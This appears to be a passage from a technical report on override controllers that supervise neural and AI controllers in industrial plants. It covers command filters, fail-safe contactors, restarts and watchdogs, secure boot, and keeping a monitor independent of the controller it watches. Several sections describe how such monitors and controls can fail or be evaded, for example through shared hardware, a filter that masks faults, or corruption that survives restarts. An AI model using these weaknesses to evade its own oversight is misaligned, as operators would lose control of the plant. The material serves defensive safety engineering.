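At 80 °C the filter allows the full 100 kW. It allows 50 kW at 90 °C, 10 kW at 98 °C and nothing at 100 °C. At 90 °C, it passes a request for 30 kW unchanged but reduces a request for 80 kW to 50 kW.

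Hobbs and colleagues prefer a filter to a switch because it intervenes more smoothly and interferes less with the network's task. However, a filter can hide a fault. If a neural controller constantly requested full power, the filter would hold the water just below 100 °C, and no takeover would alert anyone. The filter should therefore count its corrections and hand over to the fallback controller if they continue.

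It also needs a rule for when the network stops sending commands. In the flight design, the filter keeps using the network's last command, adjusted for safety. On the vessel, that would be acceptable for a second or two, because the limit above still applies to the old command. After that, the selector should switch to the fallback controller, since the old command won't change in response to new conditions.

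### Contactors that open when a wire breaks

If replacing the command does not help, perhaps because the regulator itself has failed, the override controller cuts the heater's power by no longer supplying current to the contactor's coil. That current holds the contactor's contacts together, which keeps the heater on, and a spring separates them when the current stops.

A broken wire, a blown fuse or a dead power supply also stops the current, so each of these faults turns the heater off. This occasionally causes a spurious trip, a shutdown when nothing dangerous was happening. If the switch instead needed current to open, these faults would not cause spurious trips, but a broken wire would leave the heater on with no way to turn it off, and nobody might notice the break until an emergency.

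A spring can't separate contacts that have welded together. The usual remedy is to put two switches in series, so that either one can break the circuit, and to add a contact that reveals the weld. IDEC's *What is a force-guided relay?* explains how this works on a machine with a three-phase supply. Each relay has three power contacts, one per phase, and a feedback contact that is closed when the relay is off and open when it is on. A mechanical link joins all four. If a power contact in the first relay welds shut, the link holds that relay's feedback contact open even when the coil has no current. The second relay still stops the machine. The start circuit runs through both feedback contacts, so the machine can't restart until someone replaces the welded relay.

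General-purpose relays lack this protection. IDEC explains that their opposing contacts share a common part, and a broken spring can connect both at once. A 100 kW heater needs contactors larger than the relays in IDEC's example, but manufacturers make them with equivalent feedback contacts.

The feedback contact reveals a weld only when the coil is off, because while the heater is running, the contact is open whether or not the power contacts have welded. If the vessel runs for a year without a stop, the contactors go unchecked for that year. If both have welded by then, a trip will not cut power to the heater.

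The logic that controls the coil can fail too. *Guard interlock circuit*, part of a manual for a safety-rated programmable controller, describes a self-check. If the controller finds an error, it switches off its outputs to the contactors regardless of its program, and the outputs stay off until someone resets the controller.

### Cutting torque instead of power

If the actuator is a motor, the override controller may not need a contactor. A variable-speed drive turns its motor by switching transistors in a pattern that creates a rotating magnetic field, and a function called safe torque off interrupts this pattern. In SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety concept*, removing a 24-volt supply prevents the drive from controlling its transistors, so the motor cannot develop torque even though the drive still has mains voltage. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* lists lower cost and shorter response times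 as advantages of safe torque off over external contactors.

The motor then coasts to a halt. Schneider Electric's *Requirements for Using the Safety-Related Function STO* also warns of electric shock, because the drive's internal circuits remain live. Before opening the cabinet, a technician has to disconnect the power with a separate switch.

Safe torque off works for motors because a motor needs a coordinated pattern of transistor switching to keep turning, and a few failed transistors cannot produce one. According to *Safe torque off function*, from a drive manual, the shaft of a permanent-magnet motor may still turn by up to 180/p degrees after such a failure. If p is the number of pole pairs, as is usual, a motor with four pairs could turn by 45 degrees, which could crush a hand.

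The same method would be a poor choice for the heater, because any current heats it, whatever the pattern. If a semiconductor in the vessel's regulator failed as a short circuit, removing its control signal would not stop the current, so the vessel needs the contactor.

### Stop categories and the reset button

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 60204-1 (2016) defines three ways to stop a machine. A category 0 stop removes power from the actuators immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the actuators powered until they bring the machine to a controlled halt, then removes the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on afterwards. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* describes the same three categories in NFPA 79, the American standard.

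The categories were written for moving machinery, but opening the vessel's contactor amounts to a category 0 stop. A large fan might coast for minutes after a category 0 stop, so braking it first under category 1 could be safer. A robot arm holding a heavy part may need category 2, because it could drop the part if its motors lost power.

IEC rules require an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on the machine's risk assessment, and to override every other function in every mode. They allow power to stay on if removing it would create additional risks, as long as something monitors the stopped machine and removes power if it starts to move.

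When a neural controller runs the machine, the drive or the fallback controller should brake it during a category 1 stop. The neural controller must not do this, since it may be the reason for the stop. A timer in the override controller should remove the power if braking takes too long.

Drive manuals differ on whether safe torque off is enough for an emergency stop. *Connection of the safety module*, from an inverter manual, also requires electrical isolation, for example through a mains contactor. IEC is less strict, noting that removing only the power that produces torque or force can be sufficient. It has a separate function, emergency switching off, for electrical hazards. This distinction is more useful here because the override controller only has to remove the torque to stop a neural controller from driving a pump. Disconnecting the supply is necessary when someone is touching a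 live cable.

An emergency stop command stays in force until a person resets it by hand at the device that issued it. The reset must not start the machine; it only allows someone to start it with a separate action. IEC wrote these rules for stops that a person triggers, but they suit automatic trips just as well. A relay can keep the stop in force if its coil is powered through one of its own contacts. When the relay drops out, that contact opens, and the coil stays off until someone presses the reset button.

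Not all equipment includes such a latch. The inverter in *Connection of the safety module* restarts automatically when the request for safe torque off ends, and according to the manual, the user is responsible for adding a circuit that waits for confirmation. If the vessel's contactor behaved that way, it would close again as soon as the reading fell below 106 °C, restoring full power if the neural controller was still requesting it.

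### Five seconds from water to contactor

With a trip point of 106 °C, the contactor must open within 5 seconds of the water reaching that temperature. The budget below shows one way to divide the 5 seconds. Its figures are assumed for illustration, and a designer would take real ones from data sheets and confirm them with a test.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Heat passes through the thermometer's metal sheath | 4.0 s |
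| The input circuit converts the signal to a number | 0.3 s |
| The logic reads the number and acts on it | 0.2 s |
| Two more readings confirm the first | 0.2 s |
| The relay and contactor open | 0.1 s |
| Reserve for ageing parts | 0.2 s |
| **Total** | **5.0 s** |

The thermometer dominates because its sheath has to warm up before the sensor inside can respond. If T is the water temperature and R is the reading, then roughly

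R' = (T − R)/τ

where τ is the thermometer's time constant. When the water warms at a steady rate, the reading settles into trailing it by that rate multiplied by τ. At 0.2 °C per second and with τ = 4 seconds, the reading trails by 0.8 °C, which is 4 seconds' worth of heating.

The logic takes up to two scan cycles of 0.1 seconds each. A value that arrives just after the controller has read its inputs is not read until almost a full cycle later, and the program needs another cycle to change its output. Requiring two confirming readings prevents a single burst of electrical noise from causing a spurious trip.

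Making the relay and contactor twice as fast would save only 0.05 seconds, or 0.01 °C. A sturdier thermometer with a time constant of 15 seconds would add 11 seconds of delay, during which the temperature would rise another 2.2 °C, so the trip point would have to come down from 106 to 103.8 °C. A technician replacing a broken thermometer could easily install a slower one by accident, because it might be just as accurate as the old one in a calibration test at constant temperature.

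The budget leaves no time to try the fallback controller before opening the contactor. The override controller should therefore switch to the fallback controller at a lower temperature, say 102 °C, and open the contactor at 106 °C whether or not the fallback controller has had time to work.

### When operator, override controller and AI disagree

A human operator, an override controller and a neural controller may issue conflicting commands at once, so designers must decide in advance which one prevails. Hobbs and colleagues used systems-theoretic process analysis to decide this for their autopilot. The method starts with a diagram that places controllers with more authority above those with less. The analysts then ask what happens if each signal is wrong, missing, too early, too late, or lasts for the wrong length of time. Two controllers at the same level can indicate a design flaw, because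 nothing determines how to reconcile their commands.

The network has the least authority. The filter can change the network's commands to prevent a collision or keep the aircraft inside the test area. Above the filter, an envelope protection monitor checks limits such as those on speed and roll angle, and gives control to the safety pilot if one is exceeded. The pilot can take control at any time and has final authority over flight safety.

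The analysis also found ways this order could break down. The pilot's request for control reaches the selector through the envelope monitor, so a fault in the monitor could block the pilot, who has the most authority. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the monitor to switch to the pilot by default when it has a fault. They also found that a wrong status display could leave the pilot unaware that the aircraft needed someone to fly it. Turning the filter back on when the two aircraft are already too close is also hazardous, so the controls have to check the distance and warn the crew first. These are design requirements for a test that existed only on paper, but they are easy to adopt. On the vessel, for example, the override controller should check the water temperature before an operator can re-enable the neural controller.

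The vessel can have a simpler order than the aircraft because switching off its heater is safe, though shutting off power is not safe in every process. The operator, the override controller and the safety instrumented system can each turn the heater off, and none of them can turn it on while another is holding it off. Each has a contact wired in series in the circuit that feeds the contactor's coil, so the coil receives current only when all the contacts are closed. The neural controller has no contact in that circuit. The operator's stop button has its own contact, so it does not act through the monitor as it does in the flight design.

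The operator can thus stop the heater at 85 °C for any reason but cannot overrule the override controller to keep it on at 107 °C. A pilot has more authority than a plant operator because an aircraft in flight always needs something to fly it, and because the pilot can check the instruments by looking out of the window. The vessel's operator has only a temperature on a screen, which may come from the thermometer that has failed.

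The selector works the same way. Either the operator or the override controller can use it to switch the vessel to the fallback controller, and the neural controller runs the heater only while both allow it.

### Checking commands in software

Some suppliers offer a software gate, a program that examines each of the AI's commands before it reaches the plant's controllers. Siemens' *Industrial Artificial Intelligence Orchestration Layer* describes one that can connect language models such as Claude and Gemini to factory equipment. The gate checks every suggestion against the machine's state, interlocks, permissions and the plant's rules. It also resolves conflicts between several AI systems and requires a simulated trial of each model update before deployment. Siemens' description includes no test results.

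A gate can reject one command and let production continue, whereas a contactor can only turn the whole heater off. On the vessel, a gate could block a request for 60 kW because a technician is working on the drain valve, then allow the same request an hour later. It can also record why it rejected a command.

The gate acts only on commands that pass through it, so it cannot stop a regulator that has failed at full power or correct a command that it accepted ten minutes ago under different conditions. If the gate crashes, new commands stop reaching the PLC, which may continue with the last one. The gate also runs on networked computers, so an attacker who reaches the AI may be able to reach the gate.

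*Method and System for Independent Supervision of Critical Actions* (2026), an anonymous disclosure, proposes a hardwired cut that avoids the network, for use in industrial plants such as drilling rigs. A person operates a manual device with no network connection, and a separate safety controller and relay then isolate a critical valve from the main control system. Nobody can then change the valve remotely, even through a cyberattack. These valves serve functions such as riser tensioning, which keeps the pipe between the rig and the seabed taut. Isolating the valve is the second of the four actions, blocking the command, and it suits the rig because the main danger there is an unwanted change. On the vessel, blocking new commands could leave the dangerous command in effect.

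The vessel would benefit from both a gate and a hardwired cut. The gate would catch most bad commands early, reducing the number of trips. But the trip at 106 °C should not depend on the gate.

### Off-switches inside AI chips

Another proposal would put the switch inside the processor that runs the network. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, suggests building thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI chip. Each block performs a simple, essential part of the chip's work, but only while it has an allowance left. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers up, rises when the block receives a valid cryptographic licence, and falls with each operation. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

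The proposed design is meant to stop people from using stolen or diverted chips without permission. It has many blocks so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. In industrial control, it would act like cutting power to the computer, but slowly. Petrie suggests licences that last for days so that a broken connection does not disable legitimate users, whereas the vessel can overheat in 150 seconds.

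Such chips could even make an override controller's work harder. If a licence expired during normal operation, the neural controller would stop without warning and the fallback controller would have to take over. The allowance also returns to zero at power-up, so a neural controller restarted by the override controller would have to wait for new licences before it could run.

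## What does restarting the AI controller achieve?

A restart stops every program on the neural controller's computer, clears the working memory and loads the software again from storage. This works even when nobody knows what went wrong. Engineers restart computers either after a failure or on a schedule, before anything has visibly failed, and an override controller can do both.

### Restarting after a failure

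The simplest trigger for a restart is a watchdog timer. In *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018), Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues let the software reset the timer only after a fresh command had reached the plant. An untrusted controller, which they suggest could be a neural network, shares one processor with a fallback controller and a checking program. Every 50 milliseconds the checking program decides which controller's command to use and stores the decision with the number of the current cycle. Another task compares that number with the real cycle number, sends the command and resets the watchdog. If the stored number is old, the task doesn't reset the watchdog, and the processor restarts.

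The team then deliberately caused faults while the processor controlled a simulated pendulum and a laboratory helicopter. When the untrusted controller stopped sending commands or commanded maximum voltage in the wrong direction, the fallback controller took over without a restart. When the operating system froze, or another task monopolised the processor or the serial port, the watchdog restarted everything. The plant stayed safe throughout. This division of labour is sensible because a restart is needed only when the fallback controller itself cannot run.

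Nothing computes new commands during the restart. Jagtap and colleagues assume that the actuators hold the last command, so every command must be safe both for one cycle and for one cycle plus a restart, which together take 300 milliseconds. On the heated vessel, suppose that the computer takes 40 seconds to reboot. At 104 °C, the heater could safely hold at most 50 kW for that long, which would add 4 °C, and the hot element could add up to 2 °C more afterwards. The longer the reboot, the fewer commands are safe, and for some plants none are. Jagtap and colleagues cut their boot time from seconds to under 250 milliseconds by skipping every start-up step that the control programs did not need.

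A watchdog also has to allow for boot time. If it starts counting at power-up and expires after 10 seconds, a computer that takes 40 seconds to boot will restart forever. The override controller should therefore start the watchdog only after the boot has finished, and enforce a separate limit on boot time.

### A timer that the processor can set only once

A watchdog does not stop an intruder who keeps resetting it on time. Abdi and colleagues therefore restart the controller on a schedule, whether or not anything seems wrong, and choose each restart time so that the plant will still be recoverable when the restart happens.

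The controller's software sits in read-only storage. After a restart, the computer loads this software and keeps all outside connections off except those to the sensors and actuators. An intruder needs a connection to get in, so the software remains trustworthy while the connections are off. Abdi and colleagues call this short period a secure execution interval. During it, the fallback controller runs the plant while another program calculates how long the plant could withstand the worst possible commands and sends the result to a separate timer. The connections then come back on and the main controller takes over. When the calculated time is up, the timer restarts the computer again.

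The team used a small microcontroller as the timer and wired it to the main processor's reset pin. After each restart, it accepts one countdown time and ignores all further messages until the countdown ends. Neither a neural controller nor an intruder who takes over after the time is set can postpone the restart. If the plant is so close to a limit that no restart time would be safe, the secure interval continues while the fallback controller moves the plant away from the limit, until a safe restart time exists.

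### Three conditions for a safe restart time

Abdi and colleagues prove a theorem about which restart times are safe. In slightly simplified notation, the plant is in state *x* when the main controller takes over. The restart begins *δ* seconds later and lasts *r* seconds, and the fallback controller then has *a* seconds to recover the plant. Reach[0, *t*](*x*, *C*) is the set of all states the plant could pass through in the next *t* seconds under controller *C*, and Reach[*t*](*x*, *C*) is the set of states it could be in at exactly *t* seconds.

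U is the untrusted controller, which may issue any command within the actuators' range, and F is the fallback controller. S is the set of states within the safety limits, and R is the recoverable set, from which F can keep the plant within those limits. Finally, Y = Reach[δ + r](x, U) is the set of states in which the plant could be when the restart finishes. The restart time is safe if

1. Reach[0, δ + r](x, U) ⊆ S, so even the worst commands keep the plant within its limits until the restart has finished;
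2. Reach[0, a](Y, F) ⊆ S, so the plant also stays within its limits while the fallback controller recovers it;
3. Reach[a](Y, F) ⊆ R, so the plant ends the recovery in the recoverable set.

The proof divides the future into the time until the restart ends, the recovery, and the time after the recovery. Conditions 1 and 2 cover the first two periods directly, and condition 3 covers the third by the definition of the recoverable set. The proof doesn't depend on why a command is bad, so the theorem applies whether the command comes from a badly trained network or an intruder.

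The program finds a restart time by trying a candidate value, lengthening it if the conditions hold and shortening it if they fail. It then subtracts the time spent calculating, because the plant's state changes during the calculation.

The worst command for the vessel is full power, which warms the water by 0.2 °C per second. The hot element can add 2 °C after the heater goes off, so the water must be no hotter than 108 °C when the fallback controller takes over. Water that starts at 80 °C can therefore warm by 28 °C, which takes 140 seconds at full power. The restart must begin within 100 seconds if the heater holds its last setting during the 40-second reboot, or within 140 seconds if the override controller cuts the heater's power during the reboot.

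Condition 2 prevents an overshoot that Condition 1 alone would have allowed. The heater could have stayed on for 110 seconds, leaving the water at exactly 110 °C when the reboot finished. The stored heat would then have carried it over the limit with the fallback controller in charge.

| Water temperature when the timer starts | Latest restart, heater left on | Latest restart, heater off during the reboot |
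|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 100 s | 140 s |
| 90 °C | 50 s | 90 s |
| 100 °C | No time left | 40 s |

A thermometer that reads 1 °C low would take 5 seconds off each of these times.

Researchers make different assumptions about what an actuator does during a reboot. Abdi and colleagues, like Jagtap and colleagues, assume that it holds the last command. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) uses one model for at least ten protective designs and sets the command to zero while the controller restarts. Real output modules can do either, depending on their settings. An engineer who assumed zero for a heater that holds its last setting would set the vessel's timer 40 seconds too late.

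### Tests on a helicopter and a warehouse

Abdi and colleagues tested the design on two different plants. One was a laboratory helicopter with two rotors, mounted on a stand that lets it rise, tilt and travel in a circle. The other was a warehouse room with heaters and coolers, simulated on a PC that received commands from the real controller board.

| | Helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Rotors must not hit the surface below | Room must stay between 20 and 30 °C |
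| Longest safe time before a restart | 1.23 s | 6,235 s |
| Reboot time used to estimate availability | 0.39 s (measured) | 10 s (assumed) |
| Share of time the main controller runs | 64.3% | 99.9% |

The last row is an average weighted toward the states in which each plant usually operates. Restarts take up almost none of the main controller's time in the warehouse, where the temperature changes very slowly, but more than a third of it in the helicopter.

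The tests assumed that an intruder had already broken in, and measured how much damage the intruder could do. In one helicopter test, the attack killed the main control program at a random moment. In another, it replaced the sensor readings with false ones, and the earlier it struck, the less progress the helicopter made along its path. The harshest attack switched off the rotors as soon as each secure interval ended. The helicopter never hit the surface in these tests, but under the harshest attack it made no progress because it spent most of its time rebooting or recovering. In the warehouse test, the attack turned on both heaters when the room was at 25 °C and the air outside was at 45 °C. The computer restarted before the room passed 30 °C, and the fallback controller brought the temperature back down.

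These results support the theorem on real hardware, though the tests covered only one physical plant and a handful of attacks. They also show that a plant can stay safe while doing no useful work. A neural controller with a lasting fault could cause the same problem in a factory, even without an attack.

Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks*, created the secure interval without a restart, which reduced the time lost. They used ARM TrustZone, a processor feature that runs trusted programs in a partition that other software cannot reach. Switching to that partition takes less than 12 microseconds, while a reboot takes 390 milliseconds. The helicopter's main controller was available 85.1% of the time, compared with 51.2% with restarts. The restart figure is lower than in 2017 partly because the averages were calculated differently in the later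 paper. The warehouse's controller was available 99.9% of the time with either method.

Without a restart, corrupted software in the main partition stays corrupted. The team therefore added an occasional restart, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening at each secure interval. Before restarting, the fallback controller brings the plant to a state from which it can stay safe throughout the reboot.

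### What the reboot costs the vessel

The vessel warms slowly, but the neural controller takes a long time to reboot, at 40 seconds. If the secure interval lasts one second and the heater stays on during reboots, the controller runs for 100 seconds out of every 141, or 71% of the time. Cutting the heater's power during reboots raises this to 77%, but the contactor would then open almost 480 times a day. Shortening the reboot to 4 seconds would raise it to 96%, even with the heater left on.

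Most of this drawback disappears if the fallback controller has its own hardware. Jagtap and colleagues acknowledge that restart time does not limit such designs the way it limits theirs. An override controller on the vessel can first switch the heater to the fallback controller, which holds the water at 80 °C, and then restart the neural controller's computer. The reboot could take ten minutes without endangering anything. Scheduled restarts could also run once a night instead of every 100 seconds, because the monitor would catch dangerous commands in between.

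*Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes another way to avoid the gap. Several controllers take turns, and each reboots while the others work. With n controllers and a reboot time of r, each must run for at least r/(n − 1) before handing over. On the vessel, each turn would last at least 40 seconds with two computers and at least 20 seconds with three. This keeps a controller available at all times, but if the controllers run identical copies of a network, they all have the same flaws.

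### What a restart cures

A restart clears faults that exist only in working memory. It ends a hang, frees memory that a faulty program has failed to release, and removes malware that has not reached permanent storage. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of resilient control systems, warns that sophisticated attackers can hide in a controller's memory indefinitely if it is not restarted. A restart also repairs a neural network whose weights have been accidentally altered in memory, for example by an electrical disturbance, because the computer reloads the original weights.

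Restarting does not fix a flaw that was already in the network's learned parameters when training ended. The experimental cooling-tower network at CERN, which set the fan speed outside its range at certain temperatures, would make the same mistake after every restart. Correcting it requires changing the network, which researchers treat as a separate problem called repair. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) addresses this problem.

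A language-model agent falls between these cases. Its trained weights survive a restart unchanged, but the text it has accumulated while working may not. If the agent has misread an alarm and based an hour of decisions on the mistake, a restart can clear the error. The error may return if the agent rereads the same alarm log, and it certainly can if the software reloads the agent's saved notes.

A restart also leaves in place the weakness that let an intruder in. Abdi and colleagues note in their 2017 paper that the same attack may work again, and that restarting alone may even make it easier. Their software therefore shuffles the order in which it creates and runs its tasks after each restart, so that the attacker cannot rely on what worked before. *YOLO*, short for "You Only Live Once", combines resets with similar changes every few seconds and relies on the plant's inertia to keep it running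 during each reset.

The same 2017 paper works out when restarts at fixed intervals help. If p is the chance that an attack succeeds between two restarts, the chance that the plant is still undamaged after n intervals is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the computer restarts every hour, an attack that needs two uninterrupted hours never succeeds, because p is zero. An attack with a 1% chance of success in each hour has a 21% chance of succeeding within a day.

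Restarts can even increase the danger. In one of the paper's examples, an attack tends to succeed either after about 30 seconds or after about 350. Restarting every 20 seconds blocks the slow route but gives the attacker many attempts at the fast one. Between roughly 100 and 380 seconds, damage is more likely than it would be without restarts.

The formula also applies to accidental faults. Scheduled restarts work well against faults that build up slowly, such as a memory leak, but much less well against faults that can occur at any moment, such as a flaw in the network that appears whenever the plant enters a certain state.

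The difference also helps with diagnosis. If the neural controller works normally after a restart, the fault was probably in memory. If it proposes the same bad command when the same readings return, the fault is probably in the network or its inputs, so further restarts won't help. A restart erases much of the evidence, however, so the override controller should record the recent readings and commands first. Two-stage watchdogs already allow time for this. When the first timer expires, the watchdog puts the outputs in a safe state and starts a second timer, which gives the computer time to save its records before the reset.

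### Controllers that keep learning

Read-only storage suits a network that never changes, but some neural controllers keep learning, like the building controller that updates itself every night. If the computer always reloads the original network, every restart erases what the controller has learned since. If it reloads the latest version, it may bring back the fault that caused the restart.

The usual compromise is to save checkpoints, which are copies of the controller's state at known times. The main difficulty is that people often discover an attack late. *Cyber-Physical System Checkpointing and Recovery* (2018) describes a method that records the plant's state over a sliding window long enough to cover this delay, then calculates forward from an older state that is still trustworthy. The same idea would suit a learning controller. If the vessel's network updates every night and engineers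 need up to three days to notice a bad update, the last three checkpoints are all suspect, and the computer needs a fourth.

Other saved information carries the same risk. Some controllers need earlier sensor readings, for instance to smooth out noise. In their 2018 paper, Abdi and colleagues let the trusted partition save these readings before a restart and load them afterwards. They strongly advise against relying on anything saved from the main partition, because corrupted values could carry the attack across the restart. They also assume that updating the stored software requires physical access while the plant is stopped. This is good protection, but it would not work for a network that updates every night.

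A practical arrangement for the vessel would be to store two networks, the latest and the last one that an engineer tested and approved. The computer could load the latest network after a power failure, but it should load the approved one after a takeover by the override controller.

### Signed images

Reloading the software helps only if the stored copy is sound. Hounsinou, Banerjee and colleagues (2021), in *Work-in-Progress*, address attackers who alter the stored operating system or control program, so that the attack survives every reboot. Their remedy is secure boot. The developer signs each file cryptographically, and at startup the computer runs each file only if it passes a check. A security chip checks the program that starts the computer, that program checks the operating system, and the operating system checks the control application.

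When the team changed one byte of the operating system on a small test computer, a check at startup stopped the altered system from loading. Over 1,000 runs, the check added an average of about 29 milliseconds to a boot of about five seconds. Checking a large neural network would take longer because the computer has to read the whole file. At 500 megabytes per second, a 20-gigabyte language model would take 40 seconds to check, as long as the vessel's entire reboot.

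If a check fails, the computer in Hounsinou and colleagues' design locks itself and becomes unusable. This would be dangerous if the plant depended on that computer, but it is the right response on a vessel with a separate fallback controller, which can run the heater until someone installs a sound copy. The signature proves only that a file has not changed since the developer signed it, so the check does not detect a badly trained network.

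### Deciding whether to reboot a live process

A restart interrupts work, so it can be hard to decide whether a suspicion alone justifies one. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained an agent to make this decision. Their test system was a software replica of a small industrial network, with three supervisory computers and two PLCs that control two water tanks. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of network traffic and chooses one of seven actions. It can do nothing, reset one of the computers, reset one of the tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its password and network address. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that a reset can briefly interrupt production.

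Le and Stadler express the trade-off in penalty points. Resetting a supervisory computer adds 2 points and resetting a tank process adds 3, so resetting everything adds 12. A tank process that an attacker has corrupted adds 10 points for every 30 seconds it stays corrupted.

Suppose the agent thinks a tank process is corrupted with probability q. Waiting one more period loses 10q points on average, so a reset that loses 3 points is worthwhile within that period if q is above 30%. If the corruption would otherwise last five periods, waiting loses 50q points on average, and the reset is worthwhile if q is above 6%. The right threshold therefore depends heavily on how soon someone else would notice the problem.

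The researchers compared their agents with a simple rule that weighs the expected loss from an intrusion against the loss from a reset. In simulation, the best agent consistently outperformed this rule against three kinds of attacker. On the replica network, over 20 trials per attacker, it did nearly as well as an agent that could see the attacker's every move. Pogorelec cautions that the best agent's estimates rely on a model of how the attacker behaves. Le and Stadler did not test the agent on other networks or against other attacks.

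The fixed penalty for a reset is a bigger problem for an override controller. In the study, every reset carries the same penalty whatever the tanks are doing, and it takes effect immediately. On the vessel, the effect of a reset depends on when it happens. A 40-second reboot barely changes the temperature if the heater is holding 5 kW, but adds 8 °C if it is holding 100 kW. The agent could not distinguish these cases because it receives network traffic but no plant measurements. Le and Stadler leave operational safety to future work.

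The agent is also a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, so giving it sole control of restarts would put one hard-to-inspect network in charge of another. It could still be useful as an adviser. On the vessel, it could request a restart when the traffic looks suspicious, and the override controller would grant the request only after the fallback controller had taken over the heater.

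## How is the monitor kept separate from the system it watches?

An override controller can restart a faulty neural controller only if the fault hasn't also disabled the override controller. Two devices in separate cabinets may still share a power supply, a thermometer or a design mistake, so one event can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

### Why protection belongs outside the controller

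Koelemij contrasts most AI safety work, which aims to make the AI trustworthy, with process safety, the discipline that prevents fires, explosions and toxic releases in plants. Process safety engineers assume that operators, controllers, software and sensors can all be wrong, and work out how to keep the process safe when they are. A plant's controller should therefore never be the last safeguard against its own errors. Koelemij would let an AI system optimise, advise and coordinate, but would keep protection in separate, deterministic devices, which always respond to the same readings in the same way.

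Even a very good neural controller needs a separate monitor. Suppose engineers had trained the heated vessel's network to turn the heater off above 106 °C instead of adding a monitor. Normal operation would have given the network few examples of such temperatures, and whatever made it overheat the water might also stop it from responding correctly. The safeguard would be most likely to fail when it was needed. A separate monitor that failed on one demand in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, would still turn the heater off on the other ninety-nine.

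Keeping the monitor separate means the vessel needs a second thermometer with its own wiring and calibration, and the monitor cannot use much of what the network has learned about early signs of trouble.

### What the two can share by mistake

| Shared item | How one event could defeat both controllers on the heated vessel |
|---|---|
| Processor | A program that monopolises the processor stops the monitor's checks |
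| Memory | Faulty network software overwrites the trip temperature |
| Clock | The clock stops, and so does the timer that should have detected the hang |
| Power supply | A voltage dip corrupts both computers but is too short to open the contactor |
| Sensors | A thermometer reads 10 °C low, so the neural controller holds the water at 90 °C and the trip set for 106 °C acts at 116 °C |
| Network | A flood of messages delays the trip signal as well as the neural controller's commands |
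| Engineering workstation | Malware on the laptop that programs both devices alters both programs |
| Vendor | Both devices contain the same faulty software library |
| Design team | Engineers who forget the heat stored in the element leave it out of both the training simulator and the trip calculation |

A drawing of the plant will usually show whether the monitor and the system it watches share a processor or power supply. Somebody has to ask whether one team designed both devices and whether one laptop can reprogram them, because the drawing won't show either.

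Lerner (2015), in *Trustworthy Embedded Computing for Cyber-Physical Control*, a doctoral dissertation at Virginia Tech, sets five requirements for a trusted component in a control system:

1. Engineers have analysed all of its source code and its implementation.
2. It has its own hardware for computing, memory and internal communication, and relies on no outside component for part of its work.
3. It communicates with untrusted components only through isolated hardware queues of limited length.
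4. Nothing can bypass or disable it, and it performs a fixed set of essential functions.
5. Nobody can change its critical parts, such as the rules it checks, without physical access or a provably secure procedure.

The list is a good test for shared hardware and software, but it leaves out sensors, vendors and design teams.

### Partitions on one chip

The cheapest way to separate the monitor from the neural controller is to run them in different partitions of the same computer, which requires no extra hardware. A program called a hypervisor creates the partitions and gives each its own operating system and its own part of the memory. Nesti and colleagues used this arrangement for their pendulum and rover. If the network's software hangs, the monitor still gets its share of processor time.

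Lerner objects that the partitions still use the same processor, memory and internal connections, and that a commercial hypervisor is probably too complex to verify formally in full. The same objection applies to ARM TrustZone, the processor feature that Abdi and colleagues used to protect their fallback controller. Lerner cites a flaw that a security researcher reported in one version of TrustZone's software in 2014. The flaw let an attacker who already controlled the ordinary partition's operating system write to the protected partition's memory, and possibly run programs there.

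One flaw does not make every partition unsafe. But partitions protect better against accidents than against intruders, and they do not protect against a fault in the chip or its power supply.

### Two processors that check each other

Wen and Tan (2026) put two different processors on one chip and made each check the other. One is an ordinary ARM core, and the other is made of configurable logic, circuits that engineers can rewire by loading a new design. Their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, was supported by Volvo Group and concerns an emergency stop for autonomous vehicles in confined areas.

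Each processor reads the stop button through its own contacts and makes its own decision. Every 5 milliseconds it sends the other a 32-bit message containing its status, a counter, a pattern that changes with the counter, and a checksum. The counter reveals lost or repeated messages, and the checksum reveals corrupted ones. If the two processors disagree for 30 milliseconds, the one that detects the disagreement enters an error state, which lasts until someone presses a reset button. Each processor also tests its own memory and has a watchdog.

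To test the design, Wen and Tan disconnected input wires on one processor and, in other trials, injected software faults that made it report itself unhealthy. The other processor detected the problem every time, including when they swapped the processors' roles.

Wen and Tan acknowledge in their thesis that the cross-check misses any fault that affects both processors in the same way. A disturbance in the shared power supply could do this, and so could a mistake in the specification, because both processors follow the same rules for moving between normal operation, stop and error. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related machine controls, includes a checklist for common-cause failures with a pass mark of 65 points. Wen and Tan give their design 80, but 25 of those points are for protection against electromagnetic interference, which they did not test on the prototype. Without those 25 points,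 the score would be 55.

The prototype's output is also unfinished. The two processors only switch indicator lamps, and no circuit combines their decisions into one stop signal. That circuit will have to treat an unhealthy processor as a request to stop, because a processor in the error state withdraws its stop request and signals that it is unhealthy instead. A fault in one processor can put both into that state, so a circuit that responded only to stop requests might receive none, even if someone pressed the button.

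On the vessel, cross-checking inside the override controller would reveal many of the monitor's own faults. The neural controller would still have to run on a different chip to be separate from the monitor.

### A hardware guard at the controller's pins

In Lerner's own design, which the Virginia Tech group developed with colleagues at Georgia Tech, every signal between the controller and the sensors, actuators and network passes through a guard circuit built in configurable logic. The controller's software cannot access this circuit. If a command breaks a limit, or an essential command fails to arrive, a simple backup controller takes over.

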